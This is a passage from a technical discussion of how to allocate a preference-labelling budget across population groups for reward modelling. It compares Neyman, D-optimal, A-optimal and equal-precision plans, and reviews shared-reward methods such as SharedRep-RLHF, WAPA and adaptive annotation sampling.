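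Some combinations of traits are so rare that there is almost nobody to recruit. Prolific's *How to create a representative sample* gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.2% of the population, or 0.6 of a person in a sample of 300. Even the largest standard US sample, with 4,500 people, would include only about nine. A US sample balanced on politics and ethnicity can have at most 1,200 people, compared with 8,000 if it is balanced on politics but not ethnicity. Meyer, Russell and colleagues (2021), in *Minority stress, distress, and suicide attempts in three cohorts*, left Asian and Native American people out of a national study of sexual minorities because they did not expect to find enough, even with Gallup's daily interviews.

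A sample can miss a rare subgroup entirely and still look accurate. Prolific measures accuracy as the share of demographic requirements met, and it lets researchers drop the age limits on places that stay empty after 48 hours. Suppose a sample of 1,000 people, each with requirements for age, sex and ethnicity, reserves 20 places for Asian women aged 28 to 37, and older Asian women fill all of them. The sample meets 2,980 of its 3,000 requirements, so it is 99.3% accurate, even though it includes no one from the subgroup. A developer can catch this by checking the count for each subgroup that matters.

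The few people who qualify may also be asked to do an unreasonable amount of work. If 0.2% of Prolific's 200,000 active participants have a trait, there are 400 of them. Collecting 10,000 labels at 21 per person would take 476 people, more than the whole group, and other developers may want to recruit the same people. Many of the comparisons will also be about the group itself, so its members will have to read insults aimed at them. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter note that raters exposed to hateful or violent material often lack mental health support.

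In some places, taking part is dangerous. During the survey in *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda*, researchers issued 1,706 recruitment coupons, and participants redeemed 455. Recruitment slowed after the arrest of three activists in June 2008 and again after police arrested alleged homosexuals that September. Higher pay would not have made taking part safer, and it could have pressured poorer men to take the risk.

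## Dividing a labelling budget between groups

A developer that knows what a label from each group costs must decide how many to buy from each. Suppose group A makes up 95% of the target population and group B 5%. An independent label costs $1 from A and $20 from B, including recruitment, and the budget is $1,000. The developer shows everyone the same comparison and wants to know what share prefers response X. Both groups are close to evenly split, so one label has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points in either group. In this example, four reasonable criteria lead to very different plans.

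| What the plan makes as small as possible | Labels from A | Labels from B | Standard error for A | Standard error for B | Standard error for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the population average (Neyman allocation) | 810 | 10 | 1.8 points | 16.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Joint uncertainty about both groups (D-optimality) | 500 | 25 | 2.2 points | 10.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Sum of the two variances (A-optimality) | 183 | 41 | 3.7 points | 7.8 points | 3.5 points |
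| Larger of the two variances (equal precision) | 48 | 48 | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |

B receives $190 under the first plan and $952 under the last. If 60% of B prefers X, the majority of B's labels will favour the wrong response about 27% of the time under the first plan, counting half of all ties as wrong. This error rate falls to 15%, 10% and 8% under the other three plans. The majority of A's labels is also wrong about 8% of the time under the last plan, but almost never under the first two.

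### Where the four plans come from

Neyman allocation and A-optimality both minimize a weighted sum of variances. Write c for the price of a label, σ for its standard deviation, n for the number of labels and a for the weight on a group's variance, so that the sum is

$$\sum_g a_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}.$$

One more dollar for group g buys 1/c labels and reduces the sum by about aσ²/(cn²). In the best plan, that reduction is the same for every group, because otherwise the developer could gain by moving a dollar from one group to another. It follows that

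$$n_g \propto \sigma_g\sqrt{\frac{a_g}{c_g}}.$$

To estimate the population average, the developer weights A's result by 0.95 and B's by 0.05. The variances are weighted by the squares of those shares, so the numbers of labels are in the ratio 0.95 to 0.05/√20, or 0.95 to 0.011. Multiplying these by the prices gives a spending ratio of 0.95 to 0.224, so B gets 19% of the budget. Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, traces the version of this rule without prices to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The version with prices is a standard option in survey software, such as the SAS procedure documented in *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*.

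The formula gives 9.5 labels for B, so the developer can buy either 800 labels from A and 10 from B, or 820 from A and nine from B. The first option is very slightly better. Wright warns that rounding does not always find the best whole numbers, and gives algorithms that add one label at a time. These algorithms also allow a minimum for each group, which matters for rare groups. If B were 0.5% of the population, Neyman allocation would give it about one label, which is too few to estimate how much the group varies.

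For A-optimality, both weights are 1. Spending is then in the ratio 1 to √20, or $183 to $817.

Suppose each group has its own reward with d weights. The determinant of the information matrix, which D-optimality maximizes, is then proportional to (n_A n_B)^d. On a fixed budget, it is largest when the developer spends the same amount on each group, whatever B's share of the population. The same equal split was optimal for the legal and everyday comparisons earlier.

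Equal precision requires σ²/n to be the same in both groups. *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation* (2026) notes that this quantity is proportional to the squared width of a confidence interval. One label from each group costs $21 in total, so $1,000 pays for about 48 labels from each.

Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, put the last two criteria on one scale. They minimize the p-norm of the groups' variances, which is their sum at p = 1 and the largest of them at p = ∞. With prices added, the best plan is

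$$n_g \propto \left(\frac{\sigma_g^{2p}}{c_g}\right)^{1/(p+1)}.$$

As p approaches zero, this becomes equal spending, which is the D-optimal plan, at the other end of the scale. A higher p gives more weight to the group the developer knows least about. At p = 2, the budget would buy about 120 labels from A and 44 from B.

Aznag and colleagues also handle the case where the σ values aren't known in advance. Their algorithm collects labels one at a time and chooses the next group using an optimistic upper estimate of each group's variance. For yes-or-no labels, this usually helps little because the standard deviation changes slowly with the split, from 50 points at 50–50 to 40 points at 80–20.

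### What the criterion takes for granted

The last three plans differ only because the two groups charge different prices per label. If a label from B also cost $1, all three would buy 500 labels from each group, while Neyman allocation would buy 950 and 50.

The plans also depend on which groups the developer recognizes. Suppose it splits A in half, say by region, and treats the halves as separate groups. Neyman allocation still gives B $190, because the two halves together count for as much as A did. But B's budget falls from $500 to $333 under D-optimality and from $817 to $691 under A-optimality. A developer can therefore reduce B's influence without changing the criterion, by dividing the majority into more groups.

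Compromise allocations near the optimum lose little precision. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a paper on survey design, proves that there is a flat region around the best mixture of proportional and Neyman allocation. In the example, too, raising B's budget from $190 to $300 increases the standard error of the population average by only 3%, and it reduces B's standard error from 16 points to 13.

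### When groups share most of their preferences

In all four plans, a label from A says nothing about B. That is too pessimistic if both groups want accurate, clear answers and differ on only a few things. A model can express this by giving each group a common reward plus a deviation of its own:

$$\theta_g = \theta_0 + \delta_g.$$

Every label helps to estimate the common part θ₀, and only the deviation δ_g has to be estimated from the group's own labels. Prus (2018), in *Optimal Designs for Prediction in Two Treatment Groups Random Coefficient Regression Models*, derives A- and D-optimal group sizes for a related model in which individuals vary randomly around their group's mean.

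To see the effect on the example, suppose earlier comparisons show that the two groups' support for a response typically differs by ω points. A's result then serves as a forecast for B, with variance ω² + σ²/n_A. If the developer combines the forecast with B's own labels and weights each by its precision, the variance of the estimate for B is given by

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}_B} = \frac{n_B}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\omega^2 + \sigma^2/n_A}.$$

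| Plan | Standard error for B, ω = 5 | Standard error for B, ω = 20 | Weight on B's own labels, ω = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman allocation | 5.0 points | 12.6 points | 10% |
| D-optimality | 4.8 points | 9.0 points | 23% |
| A-optimality | 4.9 points | 7.3 points | 39% |
| Equal precision | 5.6 points | 6.9 points | 60% |

When the groups usually differ by about five points, the plan that spends most on B produces the worst estimate for B. Even a developer who cared only about B should spend about $350 on labels from A. When the groups usually differ by 20 points, A's labels help little and the plans return to their original ranking.

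The small standard errors in the first column hold on average over many comparisons, but they are far too small for the few on which B really disagrees with A, which are the reason for recruiting B. Suppose 80% of B and 45% of A prefer X. With ω = 5, the estimate of B's support under the Neyman plan gives B's own labels a weight of only 10%, so it would average 48% and get B's majority wrong. Under the A-optimal plan it would average 59%. A developer who pools data this way should let ω differ between features, so that they can assume the groups agree about accuracy without assuming they agree about religion.

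### Minority groups in MaxMin-RLHF

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) fits a separate reward model to each group's labels and makes no use of preferences the groups share. It then trains the policy to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. This protects a minority group only if that group's reward model is accurate, and a small group supplies few labels for fitting one.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated one of the method's original experiments, in which a simulated majority prefers positive film reviews and a simulated minority prefers concise ones. They varied the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20%. The minority reached rough parity with the majority only at about 20%.

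That threshold should not be taken as a constant, because the error bound they cite for MaxMin-RLHF depends on the number of labels from the group. A group has 200 labels whether it supplies 20% of 1,000 or 2% of 10,000.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a set of K traits from everyone's labels and describes each group's reward as a weighted average of those traits:

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u.$$

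The columns of B are the traits, and w_u lists group u's weights, which add up to one. With 1,000 features and 16 traits, a group's own labels must determine 15 numbers instead of 1,000. However, a preference found in only one group needs its own trait, which the model can learn only from that group's labels.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound for every group that shrinks as the total number of labels N grows, whereas the bound for MaxMin-RLHF shrinks as the group's own number of labels grows. For a group with a 5% share, that would reduce the bound by a factor of about √20, or 4.5, if the constants were equal. The claim looks too strong for very small groups, because the bound would be just as tight for a group with a single label, and one label cannot determine 15 weights. It seems safer to expect estimates of the traits to improve with N and estimates of the weights to improve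 with the group's own labels.

They compared the methods on three tasks: film reviews, school mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue. In this version of the film-review task, the majority cares mostly about short reviews and the minority about positive ones. In mathematics, the majority mostly wants short responses, while the minority mostly wants guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score on these two tasks.

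| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, as one would expect if shared traits fit the minority imperfectly. But MaxMin-RLHF scored higher on mathematics with a 1% minority than with 5%, and SharedRep-RLHF got slightly worse as the minority grew. These results are odd, so differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The experiments also build in a preference that the groups share, for brevity in the reviews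 and correctness in mathematics, so they cannot show how much real groups have in common.

### How accuracy grows with a group's own data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a group's error by a formula with three terms:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g.$$

The first term shrinks as the group's own data grow, the second shrinks as everyone's data grow, and the third never shrinks. σ_g, τ_g and δ_g are constants to fit. One of their examples is a linear model in which groups share all the feature weights and differ only by a constant. Each group's own data then have to determine only its constant, and everyone's data determine the shared weights. In preference data, a constant would cancel when the two responses are compared, so the equivalent is a single feature, such as religious tone, whose weight differs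 between groups.

If γ_g is a group's share of the population, the data shares that minimize the average error across people are proportional to

$$\left(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2\right)^{1/(p+1)}.$$

With p = 1 and equal σ values, a group that makes up 5% of the population should supply 19% of the data. Neyman allocation at equal prices would give it 5%, because it minimizes the error in a single estimate for the whole population, where the error for B is multiplied by B's small population share before it is squared. If each person instead gets a model fitted to their own group, members of B bear the full error. At the example's prices, minimizing the average error would buy 494 labels from A and 25 from B. This nearly matches the D-optimal plan, but only because A happens to be 19 times as large as B and B's labels happen to cost 20 times as much as A's.

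Rolf and colleagues tested the idea on five datasets, including skin lesions and book reviews. The overall error barely changed as they varied each group's share of the data over a wide range, while the errors for individual groups changed considerably. A developer can therefore often help one group without raising the average error much. Giving more weight to a small group's existing data helped less than collecting a better mix.

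A pilot may not be enough to find the best mix of groups. In one experiment, the formula was fitted to a pilot of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, then used to compute the best shares for a new dataset of 40,000. Across ten random pilots, the recommended share for the same group ranged from almost zero to 82%.

Some groups gain nothing from more of their own data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text classifiers on datasets of fixed size and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its training data included any older patients. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity nor its initial error rate reliably predicted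 whether it would benefit.

The better predictor was how differently the model represents two groups' examples that have the same correct label. If the two sets of representations overlap almost completely, data from one group can replace data from the other. When fine-tuning two medical models, balancing the data by type of image raised accuracy by about three percentage points, but balancing by gender or race had little effect.

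For preference data, a developer could take the comparisons in which each group chose the first response, and compare the feature differences between the two responses across groups. If group A chooses the more accurate response and group B the friendlier one, these feature differences will look different for the two groups. But the check requires labels from both groups, and Alloula and colleagues warn that small samples make groups look more separate than they are. The check will be least reliable for the groups that cost the most to recruit.

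### Human labels where predictions fail

A developer can also let a language model predict most labels and pay people only for the rest, but some human labels remain essential. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study a budget split between verified answers and cheaper judgments of which AI answer is closer to the truth. They show that without verified answers, the estimate no longer converges on the right value. The developer must then decide whose predicted labels to replace with human ones.

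Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, answer it with a welfare function. Each person i has a written profile, and a small language model uses it to predict the chance p̂ that this person prefers the first of two responses. Person i's utility U_i is one minus the average squared error of their labels in the dataset, where a label bought from the person counts as error-free. The developer maximizes

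$$J = \sum_i w_i\, h_\rho(U_i + \varepsilon), \qquad h_\rho(u) = \frac{u^\rho}{\rho},$$

with log u in place of the fraction when ρ = 0. The weights w_i favour people who matter especially to the application. The number ρ, which is at most 1, sets how much the developer favours people whose preferences the data represent badly, and ε is a small constant. At ρ = 1, only the weighted average counts. At ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the value they use, an improvement for someone with a utility of 0.75 counts 59% more than the same improvement for someone at 0.85.

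Their method, called WAPA, selects labels greedily:

1. Three larger language models predict every label, and μ is the average of their predictions.
2. WAPA estimates the squared error of each of the small model's predictions as s = μ(1−p̂)² + (1−μ)p̂².
3. It selects the label that would raise J most. With M comparisons per person, the gain is roughly (s/M) × w_i × (U_i + ε)^(ρ−1).
4. It updates that person's utility and repeats until the budget runs out.

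Greedy selection finds the exact maximum of the estimated welfare here, although it often misses the best set in other problems. It works because a label for one person leaves everyone else's gains unchanged, and each further label for the same person adds less than the one before. The proof assumes a budget measured in labels rather than dollars, so it would not carry over directly to groups with different prices.

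The estimated error can be rewritten as

$$s = (\mu - \hat p)^2 + \mu(1-\mu).$$

The first part measures how far the small model's prediction is from that of the larger ones. The second is large whenever the larger models predict close to 50%, even if no further information could make the answer more certain. A comparison therefore scores 0.25 if all the models predict 50%, and also if the small model predicts 50% and the others predict 80%. The utility also assumes that the purchased label is error-free, which is not true for a person who would answer differently on another day.

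In the main training experiments, WAPA's budget covered 20% of the labels, a randomly chosen tenth of the people had double weight, and ρ was −5. The resulting policies recovered 75–86% of the gap in average predictive accuracy between training on predicted labels alone and training on true labels alone. BAL-PM, the best-known rival method tested, recovered 50–59%. But WAPA's accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher than BAL-PM's, which implies that the whole gap was roughly one to two points.

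The "human" labels in these experiments are synthetic preferences from a dataset called Roleplay. Language models may find such preferences easier to predict than those of real people. If so, the experiments overstate how well a method that relies on models to locate errors would work with real people's labels. Ding and colleagues also used real survey answers to test label selection, but not to train policies. In a small test, 13 people ranked generated responses by how well they suited the written profiles. WAPA's responses had about the same average rank as those from training on all true labels, but ranked first less often. The 13 people were not the ones whose preferences the profiles describe.

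The experiments also give some reason to doubt that the division of labels matters much after training. The main setting raised the favoured group's utility in the dataset by about four percentage points compared with equal weights and ρ = 1. But when the researchers trained policies under four welfare settings on two of the collections, no measure of accuracy for people in the training data varied by more than 0.13 points. Choosing which labels to buy within a setting had a larger effect than choosing whom to favour.

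### Error or disagreement?

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, adjust each group's share of the labelling budget as labels come in. They estimate each group's average rating of a set of texts from a language model's ratings of the full dataset and human ratings of a small part of it. After a first random batch of human ratings, they train a second model to predict the language model's squared error from a rater's demographic traits. They allocate the next human ratings to raters in proportion to the predicted error and use inverse weights to correct for the uneven selection.

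They tested this on politeness and offensiveness ratings from the POPQUORN dataset, with GPT-5.2 as the language model and 200 human ratings per trial. People aged 50 and over were the hardest age group to predict. Errors in the table are in percentage points.

| Task and method | Ratings from people aged 50+ | Error for people aged 50+ | Average error, three age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, random | 9.2 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
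| Politeness, adaptive | 12.2 | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness, random | 21.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Offensiveness, adaptive | 25.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

The oldest group gained a little, but the average got worse on both tasks. For offensiveness, the error for people under 35 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help particular groups, not as a general improvement. It also does not always help small groups. The rule raises or lowers a group's chance of selection relative to its share of the pool, so a small group with ordinary errors is still rarely selected. In the offensiveness test, Black raters supplied an average of 6.8 ratings under the adaptive rule and 9.0 under random selection.

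The rule also oversamples groups simply because their members disagree with one another, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose the language model's predictions are right on average for one group, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and half a point too low on average for another, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average squared errors are 1 for the first group and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for the second. Members of the first group are then twice as likely to be asked, although the predictions are biased only for the second.

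Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A developer using Neyman's rule to estimate both groups' averages would also collect twice as many ratings from the more divided group if the two were equally large and equally expensive. But a developer who wants to find the groups that a model misunderstands would spend money on the wrong group. The problem is severe for preference data, because an evenly divided group produces a squared error of at least 0.25 however well the model predicts its average.

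Adding a second rater from the same group separates disagreement within the group from the model's misjudgment of it. If two people from the group judge the same comparison independently, half the average squared difference between their labels estimates the disagreement. Subtracting that estimate from the model's squared error leaves the part due to misjudgment. In the example, the remainder would be 0 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so the second would get the extra labels.
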